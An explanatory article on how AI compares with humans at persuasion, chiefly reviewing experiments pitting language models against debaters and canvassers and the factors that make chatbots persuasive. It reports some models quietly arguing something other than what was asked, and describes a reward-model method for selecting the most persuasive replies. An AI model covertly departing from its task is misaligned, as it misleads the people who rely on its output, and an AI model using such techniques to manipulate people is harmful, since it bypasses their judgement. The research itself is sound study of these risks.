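# AI and human performance in persuasion, operational execution and insight

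## What is being compared, and how it is measured

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems do better than people at some tasks and worse at others. Most of these systems are large language models, programs that learn from a very large body of text and then produce text. Companies also run these models as agents, which use tools such as a web browser to work towards a goal over many steps. AI's capability profile is the pattern of tasks on which it does better than, as well as or worse than people. The profile is uneven, so strength at one task is a poor guide to strength at another.

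A popular hypothesis is that AI is already good at persuading people and carrying out long plans, but lacks the insight to work out anything new. Testing this requires defining these abilities, specifying which humans to compare AI with, and choosing a unit of measurement.

### Persuasion and manipulation

Persuasion means changing what someone believes, prefers or does by communicating with them. If a woman shows her colleague the timetable and this convinces him to take the train instead of driving, she has persuaded him. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind proposal for comparing AI with human cognition, uses nearly the same definition and lists persuasion as a social skill, along with negotiation and deception.

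Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their reasoning, rather than by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject. The same woman manipulates her colleague if she falsely tells him that the road is closed, or if she sulks until he gives in. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* lists other tactics, including guilt trips, peer pressure and gaslighting (making someone doubt their own judgement so that they rely on yours). *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), also from Google DeepMind, makes the same distinction. Rational persuasion changes people's minds only if the evidence survives their scrutiny, whereas manipulation bypasses or weakens that scrutiny. The paper treats deception, which it defines as deliberately causing someone to hold a false belief, as a special case of manipulation.

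The definition needs both parts, because one that mentioned only bypassed reasoning would miss many ordinary frauds. When a salesman pretends to share a customer's hobby, for example, the customer's reasoning is proper, since people with common interests do tend to deal fairly with each other, but it starts from the false premise that they share a hobby. Philosophers still disagree about how to classify such cases.

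The distinction also affects test results. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) compares eight ways of scoring models as persuaders and finds that they fall roughly into two groups, rational persuasion and manipulation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 came in the top two on four of the five rational methods and in the bottom two on all three of the manipulative methods that gave reliable scores. Much of the gap seems to arise because some of the more capable models refuse to manipulate, either openly or by quietly arguing something else. On one manipulative task, which asks the model to argue for a false claim, the ranking followed general capability once the scoring excluded attempts in which the model hadn't argued as asked. Eight methods is a small sample, but a low manipulation score can evidently mean that a model is unwilling to manipulate rather than unable to.

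### Operational execution and three kinds of insight

Operational execution is carrying a many-step task through to a usable result, including planning, using tools, correcting errors and coordinating with others. Moving house, for example, involves booking a van, redirecting the post, handing over the keys, and changing the plan if the lift breaks down. Burnell and colleagues put planning under one heading and tool use and error correction under others, but execution as used here requires all of them together. Noticing and repairing errors matters a great deal in long tasks because mistakes accumulate. A worker who gets each step right 99% of the time, and never goes back to fix anything, will finish a hundred-step job without a mistake only about 37% of the time.

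Insight is finding what was not given. The word covers at least three abilities, and researchers test them in quite different ways.

Seeing a hidden rule is the kind of insight most familiar from puzzles. For example, a person shown the numbers 2, 6, 12 and 20 sees that each is the product of two consecutive whole numbers, and continues with 30. Burnell and colleagues call this fluid reasoning, the ability to identify patterns and apply them to new problems. Scoring is easy because the tester knows the answer. The main worry is that a model's training text may have included the puzzle or one very like it, so Burnell and colleagues ask for private test sets.

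No answer key exists for a new result or idea. New results range in scale from a cook's way of thickening a sauce without flour to a mathematician's proof of an open conjecture. Testers can check a proof line by line, but they depend on expert judges or later experiments to assess a research proposal or a short story. Burnell and colleagues note that people usually expect creative work to be both novel and of high quality, and they doubt that anyone can measure its quality objectively.

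Choosing a fruitful question comes before either of these. A nurse who wonders why patients in one bay recover faster than those in the next has had an insight, even before anyone has an answer. Burnell and colleagues include "knowledge discovery" in their scheme, but they define it as generating hypotheses, experiments and solutions to scientific questions, which assumes the questions have already been chosen. Tests of the ability to choose questions are scarce because it often takes years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

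An AI system could do well at one kind of insight and badly at another, so anyone who claims that AI lacks insight needs to say which kind.

### Better than which humans?

"Better than humans" has no fixed meaning. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that on many benchmarks (standard sets of questions for testing models), "superhuman" means only that a model beats average human accuracy. The human baseline is the people an AI system is compared with, along with the time, pay, preparation and tools they had. This comparison group may be average people, selected performers, trained experts or the best in the world.

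Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, recruited people at each of these levels. The average persuaders were 132 online workers chosen to represent the UK population. The selected performers were 87 of the best from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. The trained experts were canvassers from a fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 canvassing conversations in their careers. The top level consisted of 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. Most of the debaters later returned for coaching.

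| Human persuaders | Base pay per hour | Notice of the task | Paid research | Live practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average online workers | £12 | none | none | none |
| Tournament selection | £24 | 4 days | none | 3 hours |
| Professional canvassers | £140 | 7 days | none | none |
| Elite debaters | £30 | 21 days | about 8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| The same debaters after coaching | £30 | about 6 weeks | about 16 hours | 7 hours |

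All but the ordinary online workers also competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The prizes matter because unmotivated participants on a flat fee are easy to outperform, and for years much of the evidence on AI persuasion came from comparisons with crowd workers. Even so, it is uncertain whether these groups include the best human persuaders. Debating champions win by convincing trained judges, which is not quite the same skill as changing a stranger's mind, and there is no world championship for changing strangers' minds.

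Burnell and colleagues propose rating an AI system by the percentage of people it outperforms in a representative sample of adults who have finished secondary school. This works well in the middle of the range but badly at the top. The top 1% of a sample of 1,000 adults is ten people, who are unlikely to include a champion at the task, so a system at the 99th percentile may still lose to any good professional.

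The conditions of a comparison matter as much as the choice of people. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, the AI systems beat every human group when they wrote at their own length and speed, but only matched the coached debaters when the researchers limited them to human message length and writing speed. Both comparisons are fair. The capped one comes closer to measuring skill with a given number of words, while the uncapped one measures what a campaign would get from using AI, since no campaign would slow it down on purpose. The researchers also restricted the human participants by disabling copying and pasting to keep out AI-written text, which stopped experts from pasting in paragraphs they had prepared in advance.

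Tools raise the same difficulty. A model's results depend on its harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and instructions. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model alone for those results to concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. They recommend giving the human participants the same tools. Where this isn't practical, evaluators should at least report the differences. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, asks developers to publish the human scores with their statistical uncertainty and to list any important differences between the human and AI versions of the test.

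### Two measures

The persuasive effect is the difference in final attitude, on a scale from 0 to 100, between people who had a persuasive conversation and people in a control group. It comes in percentage points. Since the two groups may not start from exactly the same place, researchers adjust for the starting attitude:

effect = (treated mean after − control mean after) − b × (treated mean before − control mean before)

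Here b is how many points higher a person tends to finish for each point higher they began. Suppose the treated group averages 42 before the conversation and 56 after it, while the control group goes from 40 to 41. The raw difference afterwards is 15 points. But the treated group started 2 points ahead, and if b is 0.9, that head start accounts for 1.8 of the 15 points, which leaves a persuasive effect of 13.2 points.

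Hackenburg and colleagues estimate the effect with a regression that also adjusts for the policy issue, the number of conversations a participant has already had, and differences among individual persuaders and among participants. Their control group chats with an AI about a neutral, non-political topic. This is a better comparison than no conversation, because any change from spending time with a chatbot or answering the same questions twice should appear in both groups and cancel out.

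An effect of 13 points is an average, so everyone may have shifted a little or a few people may have shifted a lot. It does not mean that 13% of people changed sides. A survey taken straight after the conversation also can't show how much of the change will remain a month later.

For execution the usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own, introduced. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that a model completes half the time. Researchers assemble tasks of very different lengths, time skilled people on them, let the model attempt each one and record success or failure. They then fit an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, to the chance of success against the logarithm of task length. The curve can be written as

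P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the horizon and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the fraction is one half, whatever the value of k. Take a model with a horizon of 60 minutes and, for simplicity, k = 1. On tasks that take a person 15 minutes it succeeds with probability 1/(1 + 0.25), or 80%. On tasks of four hours the figure is 1/(1 + 4), or 20%.

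The logarithm makes going from one minute to two the same step as going from one hour to two. A 60-minute horizon refers to tasks that take a person an hour. It is commonly mistaken for the model's own working time, which may be three minutes or all night. It is also commonly taken to mean that the model is dependable on hour-long tasks, but a user who needs success four times out of five would have to keep this model to 15-minute tasks. The horizon also depends on whom the researchers timed, because a repair that takes an hour for an engineer who wrote the software may take a newcomer four.

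Insight has no common unit of measurement. Puzzles can be scored by the percentage solved, but new results have to be counted and judged one at a time, and the value of a question usually becomes clear only later. Some of AI's apparent weakness at insight could therefore be due to poor measurement.

### The forecasts

In October 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote on X that he expected AI to be "capable of superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general intelligence". He warned of "some very strange outcomes" but gave no reasons in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. In 2025, according to the episode summary of Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Altman was more worried about accidental persuasion by AI than about an intentional takeover.

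Essays by people concerned with the long-term risks of AI had already given the reasons. In *Persuasion Tools*, Kokotajlo (2020) imagined chatbots that argue for a chosen ideology, and "coaches" that tell a human persuader what to say next. He argued that persuasion does not require general intelligence, that weak versions of most of these tools already existed, and that language models were improving faster than the rest of AI. He added that a machine could learn from millions of conversations which approach works on which sort of person, and that no human persuader has that much data or time. He expected slow progress, improving defences and a modest decline in how well societies reason together, and he gave a 5% chance that the problem would matter more than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

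Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021), which LessWrong's *AI Persuasion* page lists beside Kokotajlo's essay, argued that persuasion is much easier to train than acting sensibly over months. A persuasive conversation lasts minutes or hours, so a developer can pay people to chat with a model, ask them afterwards what they think, and train on the answers. Barnes therefore thought that persuasion could arrive some years before long-range planning, though she rated this as less likely than not. Her argument separates persuasion from execution, while the hypothesis under test groups them together.

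The contrary forecast put mathematics and programming first. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program against its tests in seconds, as often as the developer likes, and the result is hard to dispute. Feedback on persuasion is slower and noisier, because what people say in a survey after a chat may not match what they believe or do a month later. Humans have also depended for a very long time on persuading one another and on not being deceived, so evolution should have made them both good at persuasion and resistant to it. They faced no comparable selection for proving theorems. Much persuasion also depends on more than words, since a friend, a boss or a cult leader has a standing with the listener that a chatbot would have to acquire.

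Both camps base their arguments on feedback but disagree about how good it is. If a shift on a survey scale straight after a conversation is a reasonable proxy for real influence, training data for persuasion is easy to collect and Barnes's argument is strong. If it isn't, a model could become excellent at changing survey answers without having much effect on what people go on to do. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sam Altman warned of AI's "superhuman persuasion" in 2023* (2025) declared that 2025 had proved Altman right, but it relied mainly on lawsuits and medical reports about people who came to harm after long attachments to chatbots. These serious cases are evidence of what constant availability and agreement can do to vulnerable people, but they include no comparison with a human persuader.

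Altman's forecast and his critics' forecasts could also both be right. Altman compared persuasion with general intelligence and did not mention mathematics. AI could surpass the best human mathematicians first and still become superhuman at persuasion long before it is superhuman at everything else.

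## AI against debaters and canvassers in text conversation

Humans won the first serious contest between a machine and expert persuaders. In 2012, IBM began work on Project Debater, a system for debating champions aloud. IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate* describes its first public debates, in 2018, when it argued for subsidising space exploration against Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national champion. On 11 February 2019 it debated Harish Natarajan, a finalist at the 2016 World Universities Debating Championships, on whether to subsidise preschool. Each side had 15 minutes to prepare and ten minutes to speak, and the audience voted before and after. Project Debater argued for the subsidy, but support for it fell from 79% to 62%, while opposition rose from 13% to 30%.

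The vote slightly overstates Natarajan's advantage. Slonim, Bilu and colleagues (2021) point out in *An autonomous debating system* that the machine had only the remaining 21% of the audience to win over, while he had 87%. But human experts also did better in their broader tests. Crowd workers read opening speeches on 78 topics without knowing who or what had written them, and scored the system's speeches close to, but significantly below, those of human experts. Slonim told Scientific American, in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*, that the system was on average somewhat inferior to expert debaters. Project Debater searched some 400 million newspaper articles for relevant claims and evidence, matched its opponent's likely arguments to possible replies, and used a template to assemble the results into paragraphs.

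Large language models made most of this machinery unnecessary. Hackenburg, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts*, had OpenAI's GPT-4 write political messages in the style of the American parties and tested them on 4,955 people. The messages were about as persuasive as those of human experts, and sometimes more so. But writing a single message is easier than holding a conversation, where the other person can reply. UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025) describes a study in which 33 people chatted with either GPT-4 or a human about choices such as buying an electric car. The participants found the AI more persuasive. It wrote more and made more arguments, while the humans were better at asking questions. A sample of 33 is far too small to rely on, but the difference in volume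 reappears in a much larger set of experiments.

### How the experiments worked

Hackenburg and colleagues ran those experiments, which also supplied the table of human groups above. The first version of their paper appeared in June 2026 as *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*. The latest version narrows the title to text-based dialogue and adds a follow-up survey. The paper reports four studies with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems and 295 human persuaders tried to change the minds of 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four studies, filing their plans before collecting the data, so they couldn't choose the most flattering analysis afterwards.

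Study 1 compared AI with ordinary online workers, tournament winners and elite debaters. Study 2 retested the debaters after coaching and added a slowed-down AI. Study 3 used professional canvassers, and Study 4 tested whether canvassers or AI could get people to give away real money.

In the first three studies, each participant first rated one of ten British policy proposals, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. The rating was the average of three answers. Software then randomly assigned the participant to an AI persuader, a human persuader who was online at that moment, or the neutral control chat. The two sides took strict turns. The participant could leave after the second turn, and no conversation went beyond ten. The median conversation had six turns and lasted 14 minutes. Afterwards, the participant rated the proposal again. Nobody told participants whether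 they were talking to a person or a machine.

Random assignment kept either side from getting an audience that was easier to persuade. Live matching could still have biased the comparison, because participants assigned to a human sometimes had to wait or never found a partner, and in Studies 1 and 2 fewer people dropped out of the AI conversations. The researchers found that the waiting and missed matches did not change the AI's lead. They also calculated how small the lead could be under unfavourable assumptions about who had dropped out, and AI was still more persuasive.

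The AI persuaders were six models from four companies: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o and GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first three studies, they were instructed to persuade by supplying information, the approach that had worked best in earlier experiments.

The human persuaders had a financial incentive to do well. Tournament winners and debaters received a bonus for each conversation, equal to £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI. This came to about £8 a conversation for the tournament winners and £8.50 for the debaters, on top of their hourly pay and any prizes. The canvassers received no bonus but had far higher hourly pay. The debaters, who had an average of 8.9 years of competitive experience, also chose the ten proposals by discussing and voting on which they expected to argue most persuasively.

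### The size of the lead

AI moved attitudes by about 12.9 points more than the neutral chat did. Every human group had some effect too, but a smaller one.

| Human persuaders | Number of persuaders | Conversations | Persuasive effect | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average online workers | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
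| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

Skill and motivation clearly help, since the debaters moved people nearly twice as far as the average online workers did. The intervals for the tournament winners, debaters and canvassers overlap heavily, so these groups are hard to tell apart. Despite their experience, the canvassers did no better than talented amateurs. One likely reason is that canvassers normally talk to people and rarely type.

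Group averages can hide an exceptional individual, so the researchers also estimated an effect for each persuader in Studies 1 and 2. They counted returning debater once before coaching and once after, which gave 318 estimates for 275 people. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI average in those two studies. The estimation method pulls each person's score towards the group average, because a score based on fewer than 20 conversations is mostly noise, but this also makes an exceptional persuader harder to detect. Without the adjustment, three of the 318 scores were above the AI's by a margin that would ordinarily count as statistically significant, compared with about 16 expected by chance if everyone had equalled the AI.

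The human scores also varied very little, and the statistical model showed no detectable differences between individual elite debaters. Perhaps people at this level are equally persuasive. But a short typed chat with a stranger may also give a gifted persuader little chance to stand out. In that case, outperforming even champion debaters in these chats is weaker evidence than it seems that AI is more persuasive than the best humans.

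AI led on all ten proposals, by between 3.0 and 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among people who initially disagreed. It was 8.7 points for participants a quarter of the way up the range of starting attitudes and 3.7 for those three-quarters of the way up, although people who already agree have less room to move. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew little about the issue (7.0 points against 5.4).

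### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Board game players have improved by studying machines that beat them. To test whether persuaders could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 of the 56 returned. They spent two four-hour sessions chatting with the AI that had beaten them, reading its instructions and reviewing their own earlier conversations, each marked with how much it had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

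The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their effect reached 9.7 points, the highest of any human group, but the direct estimate of their improvement was only 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so they may not have improved at all. AI's lead over persuaders in the same study fell from 6.0 points before coaching to 4.1 after it. (The 4.6 in the table pools AI's results from three studies.) Eight hours is little training, and the result does not rule out that debaters who practise against AI from a young age will do better.

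The other half of Study 2 handicapped the AI. In Study 1, the elite debaters had averaged 54 words per reply and taken about 95 seconds to write each one, or 34 words a minute. The AI had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second, which is more than 17,000 words a minute and over 500 times the debaters' rate. That ratio exaggerates the practical difference, because an ordinary reader needs more than a minute to read 294 words. Participants received messages about five times as long, with almost no wait. At the same pace, a debater would have needed over eight and a half minutes to write one reply of that length, in a conversation that typically lasted 14 minutes.

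The constrained AI aimed at an average of 51 words a message and 92 seconds a reply. The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing the word target, some by writing too much and others too little. So the researchers reset each model's target every day to correct for what it had already written:

new target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

Here E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far and p is the share of planned conversations finished. Suppose E is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. Its next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words. If its remaining conversations average 45 words, its overall average returns to 51.

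With these limits, AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. The same models did 4.2 points better without the limits. Because the limits changed both length and delay, the experiment can't show which mattered more. Waiting a minute and a half for each short reply could itself make people lose interest, and participants rated their enjoyment of the slower conversations 6.4 points lower.

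### Claims per conversation

The researchers' explanation is that throughput lets AI present more facts. An automated system extracted every checkable claim from the persuaders' messages and searched the web to verify each one. The full-speed AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12.

Participants' ratings fit this account. Slowing the AI lowered their ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they felt they had learned, each by about 11.8 points. They also felt less understood, by 6.8 points, but rated the AI 7.5 points more human. The slowed AI was less persuasive despite seeming more human, which suggests that its lead did not come from passing as a person.

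Persuasive effect also rises with the number of claims across the whole project. Over 13 conditions, each a type of persuader or an AI model, the average number of claims accounts for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The effect follows the logarithm of the number of claims, so each extra claim adds less than the one before, and going from 5 claims to 10 adds as much as going from 20 to 40. After adjusting for the number of claims, the researchers found no statistically clear difference between AI and human persuaders.

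This high correlation rests on only 13 averages. Averaging removes the differences between individual conversations, where one more fact may do very little. The conditions also differ in more than the number of facts. A persuader who writes five times as much makes more claims, but also gives more examples, answers more objections and has more chances to raise the one point that matters to the listener. Anything else that grows with length would correlate with persuasion in much the same way. A better test would keep message length the same and vary only the number of claims.

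The coaching study allows two rough checks of the theory, and only the first supports it. The comparison between the two AI speeds suggests that tripling the number of claims is worth about 4.2 points, so the debaters' 54% increase should have been worth about 1.6. They gained 1.0, a difference well within the margin of error. The second check compares the debaters with the constrained AI. The 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 claims per conversation, so the debaters went from roughly three claims to between four and five. The constrained AI made about 12 and should have beaten them by more than three points, but it only tied. The debaters were therefore more persuasive per claim. They may have chosen better facts or fitted them better to the person, which is consistent with the UBC study's finding that humans asked better questions, but the experiment can't show which it was.

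Claim density includes false claims as well as true ones, so it doesn't measure accuracy. Some of the models were more accurate on average than the human groups and others were far less accurate, yet the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. People in a 14-minute chat seldom look anything up, so a precise but false statistic can persuade as well as a correct one until somebody checks it. The effect on the public is hard to predict. A model that persuades by supplying information could leave people better informed than ordinary political advocacy does, since much of that is selective or misleading too. An equally fluent but inaccurate model would leave them worse informed, and they couldn't tell from the conversation alone which kind of model they were talking to.

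### Donations, and what remained months later

Study 4 measured donations because, unlike agreeing with a statement, donating costs participants money. Hackenburg and colleagues worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm whose team had collected £824,297 for Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of the firm's canvassers and one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, talked to participants about the charity. The AI had instructions to explain what an individual donation achieves, in place of the general advice to supply information. Afterwards, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus.

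Compared with the neutral chat, AI raised the average donation by 21.3 points and the canvassers raised it by 6.6. A point is 1% of the bonus, or one penny, so the increases were about 21p and 7p per person. In the June version of the paper, the two effects were 17.2 and 6.4 points, and the canvassers' interval ran from 0.0 to 12.8. The claim that AI was about three times as effective therefore depends on dividing by a number that might be close to zero. The difference between the two effects is much more certain, at 10.8 points in June with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1. More people donated after talking to the AI than after talking to a canvasser, and those who donated gave more.

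Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic than the canvassers and better at all seven persuasive techniques in the questionnaire. The AI's instructions had not mentioned six of these techniques. Such uniform ratings call for some caution, because people who enjoy a conversation tend to rate everything about it highly. Still, they are evidence against the idea that AI is better with facts but people are warmer, at least in writing.

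*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings but (probably) not in the world* (Linch, 2026) argues that the paper overstates this result, because persuading people to give up a fraction of a pound may tell us little about real donations. The canvassers' record supports this objection. Their past donors had given about £36.50 each, presumably out of their own money, while the participants were deciding what to do with a small windfall from the experimenters. Fundraisers skilled at getting commitments of that size may have little special skill at collecting pennies. Still, the AI changed people's actions as well as their stated views, which the attitude studies could not establish.

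Most of the effect on attitudes faded within months. In September 2026 the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey, a median of ten months after the conversation for Studies 1 and 2 and about five months after it for Studies 3 and 4. AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI kept about 15% of its effect and people about 5%, while AI's lead shrank from more than five points to one and a half. Participants in the donation study received a new £1 bonus and chose again how much to donate, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on what they gave.

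The researchers did not preregister this follow-up, and the people who answer an invitation months later may differ from those who ignore it, but the decline is too large for that to be the most likely explanation. One chat is a small part of what a person hears about immigration or assisted dying over ten months. Some effects do last longer. Linch cites a 2024 experiment in which conversations with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, and the reduction was still present two months later, although that study had no human persuaders for comparison. Decay might not matter to a campaign that needs to change minds only for the week of a vote, but a campaign that wants lasting support would have to keep talking to people. Nobody has yet tested whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate.

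### Strangers, text and small stakes

The participants were paid to take part in a conversation, and the researchers excluded those who failed a check on whether they were engaging with it. Outside an experiment, most people ignore a political message or close the window. AI's lead therefore applies to the minority of cases in which someone has already agreed to pay attention, and getting that agreement is often the hardest part of persuasion. Whether the effect holds in real campaigns is a separate and open question.

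All the persuaders were strangers to the people they talked to. In ordinary life, we change our minds because of people whose judgement we have learned to trust over years, such as a sister, a doctor or a colleague. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that a persuader whom the audience already knows might do much better against AI than the hired debaters did.

Having to type also favoured the AI. The software blocked pasted text and stopped human persuaders from typing while they waited for an answer, so they had to write each message from scratch while the other person waited. A professional working by text would normally paste from a file of prepared replies, and could have delivered far more facts in the same time. The human scores are therefore probably lower than a well-organised team could achieve, even without AI.

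People might be more persuasive than AI face to face, where tone and expression count, but the evidence for this is weaker than one might expect. The paper cites earlier experiments in which political video was only slightly more persuasive than text, and in which attentive, non-judgemental listening did not make a video call more persuasive. Neither experiment compared people with AI, so they don't settle the question.

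Linch accepts that AI beat the experts under these conditions but rates its overall persuasive ability somewhere between that of a median person and a median professional. Linch defines persuasion far more broadly, to include building relationships, holding the attention of a mass audience and even founding an ideology, and gives more weight to the modest visible effect of AI persuasion in the world than to experiments. Both views can be right, since a system can be the best available at a 14-minute typed argument and mediocre at other kinds of persuasion. But visible effects also depend on how many people have tried to use AI this way and how hard they have tried, so the modest effects so far are an uncertain guide to its ability.

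The result was closer in Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion in front of an audience. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, in 100 of these debates against 20 experienced human debaters. Each debate had six turns, and five raters who did not know which side was the machine picked a winner and scored both sides on 11 qualities. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth of the 21 debaters by average score.

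A win rate of 51.2% is effectively a draw. It presumably corresponds to 256 of the 500 individual verdicts, which is six more than half, and chance could easily produce that margin. The ranking is also imprecise, because each human debated only about five times and a couple of lucky rounds could move someone several places. The scores for separate qualities are more informative. The model generally did better on presentation, such as clarity and confidence, and matched the humans on most matters of substance, including evidence and originality.

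The draw does not contradict the larger study, because the two studies differed in almost every respect. The draw came from an older model, and the raters were spectators judging a contest between two others, whereas Hackenburg and colleagues measured changes of mind in the person being addressed. Spectators also hear the other side immediately. In the chat experiments, nobody presented the opposing case unless the participant did, and most people could not rebut 37 factual claims in 15 minutes. Part of AI's lead in those experiments may depend on the lack of an opponent. The raters' own views shifted towards whichever side they thought had won, whether that was the model or the human.

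### Which comparison is fair

The tie between coached debaters and the constrained AI is best read as a lower estimate of what those models could do in short messages. It does not show that AI merely types faster and has no real advantage in skill. The constrained AI still had instructions to persuade by supplying information, a strategy that benefits from long messages, and no one had looked for the best way to use 51 words. A debater limited to the same length could use a good question or a single striking example, and the models might have done better with instructions to do the same.

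There is also little reason to exclude speed from a measure of persuasive ability. Working quickly doesn't make a translator less able, and a persuader who can answer every objection at once, with evidence, does what the debaters would have done if they could. The unconstrained result probably understates what a campaign would gain from AI, because it leaves out the hourly wages of human persuaders.

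The constrained result suggests that AI's lead should mostly disappear over the telephone if throughput explains that lead. People speak at roughly 150 words a minute, more than four times as fast as the debaters typed, and an AI can't speak much faster than that without losing its listener. A spoken version of the experiment with the same debaters would test this, and a large AI lead there would mean that the throughput explanation is incomplete.

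## What makes a chatbot persuasive

AI's lead over expert persuaders is recent. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled studies that directly compared persuasive messages from models and from people, and found no significant difference (Hedges' g of 0.02, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093). Hedges' g is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (how widely individual scores spread), with a small correction for sample size. If attitudes on a 0–100 scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, a g of 0.02 is half a point and the top of the interval is 2.3 points, half of AI's later lead over elite debaters.

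Persuasiveness varies widely between chatbots, and also within the same chatbot when its instructions change. A pooled average can hide these differences. Finding their causes means changing one thing at a time, which takes a very large number of conversations.

### The levers experiments

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on British adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. In more than 91,000 conversations with 76,977 participants, 19 models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Participants could leave after two turns and still be paid in full, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes.

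Software randomly chose the model, the persuasion strategy, and whether the model had any information about the participant. Some participants read a message instead of having a conversation. Because each of these was randomized separately, the researchers could estimate how much each one added to the persuasive effect.

| What changed | Comparison | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Format | Conversation with GPT-4o, against a 200-word message it wrote | 2.9 |
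| Model size | Ten times as much computation in training | 1.6 |
| Developer's post-training | GPT-4o of March 2025, against GPT-4o of August 2024 | 3.5 |
| Post-training for persuasion, open models | Selecting each reply with a reward model, against no selection | 2.3 |
| Post-training for persuasion, commercial models | The same | 0.6 |
| Instructions | "Use facts and evidence", against "be persuasive" | 2.3 |
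| Personalisation | Model has information about the participant, against none | 0.4 |

The gain from conversation was 41% for GPT-4o and 52% for the larger GPT-4.5. Part of the gain may come from the extra time people spend in a conversation, since reading 200 words takes only about a minute. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) did not find interactive messages clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but its studies were much smaller.

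For model size, the researchers compared 17 models whose training had used anything from a little computation to more than ten thousand times as much. The effect rose with the logarithm of computation:

added effect = 1.59 × log₁₀(new computation / old computation)

Doubling the computation therefore adds about half a point. The pattern was clear among open models (those anyone can download and retrain), which the researchers had all given the same further training. There was no clear pattern among commercial models, where the estimated gain was 0.3 points per tenfold increase in computation, with an interval from −1.2 to 1.9. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, although both are probably much larger.

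The likely reason is post-training, the further training that shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from a large body of text. The two versions of GPT-4o appear to be the same size, yet the newer one was 3.5 points more persuasive. By the formula above, getting that gain from size alone would take about 160 times as much computation. OpenAI has not published what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the post-training produced the gain, or whether the company meant to make the model more persuasive.

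### Training a model to persuade

The researchers also post-trained models for persuasion themselves, in two ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples. They trained open models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. This added only 0.3 points, which could easily be chance.

The second method used a reward model, a separate model that scores replies. Building and using it took four steps:

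1. Collect 56,283 conversations in which participants rated an issue before and after.
2. Train a copy of GPT-4o to read a conversation so far and predict how far the person's view will move.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, have the persuading model write 12 possible replies (20 in the third experiment).
4. Score all of them and send the one with the highest predicted effect.

This is close to the training that Barnes described in 2021, except that the persuading model is not changed. It writes several responses, and the reward model picks the best one.

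Selection added 2.3 points across the two open models. The smaller one, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to about 9, presumably the gain of "as much as 51%" in the paper's abstract. It then matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained much less, and nothing in the second experiment.

The spread between candidate replies helps to explain the difference. If their predicted effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 will on average be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 about 1.9. Writing more candidates therefore adds little, while halving the spread halves the gain. The researchers suggest that commercial models write more uniform replies, which gives the reward model less variation to choose from. They also think their method understates what selection can do, because all the candidates at each turn followed the same persuasion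 strategy.

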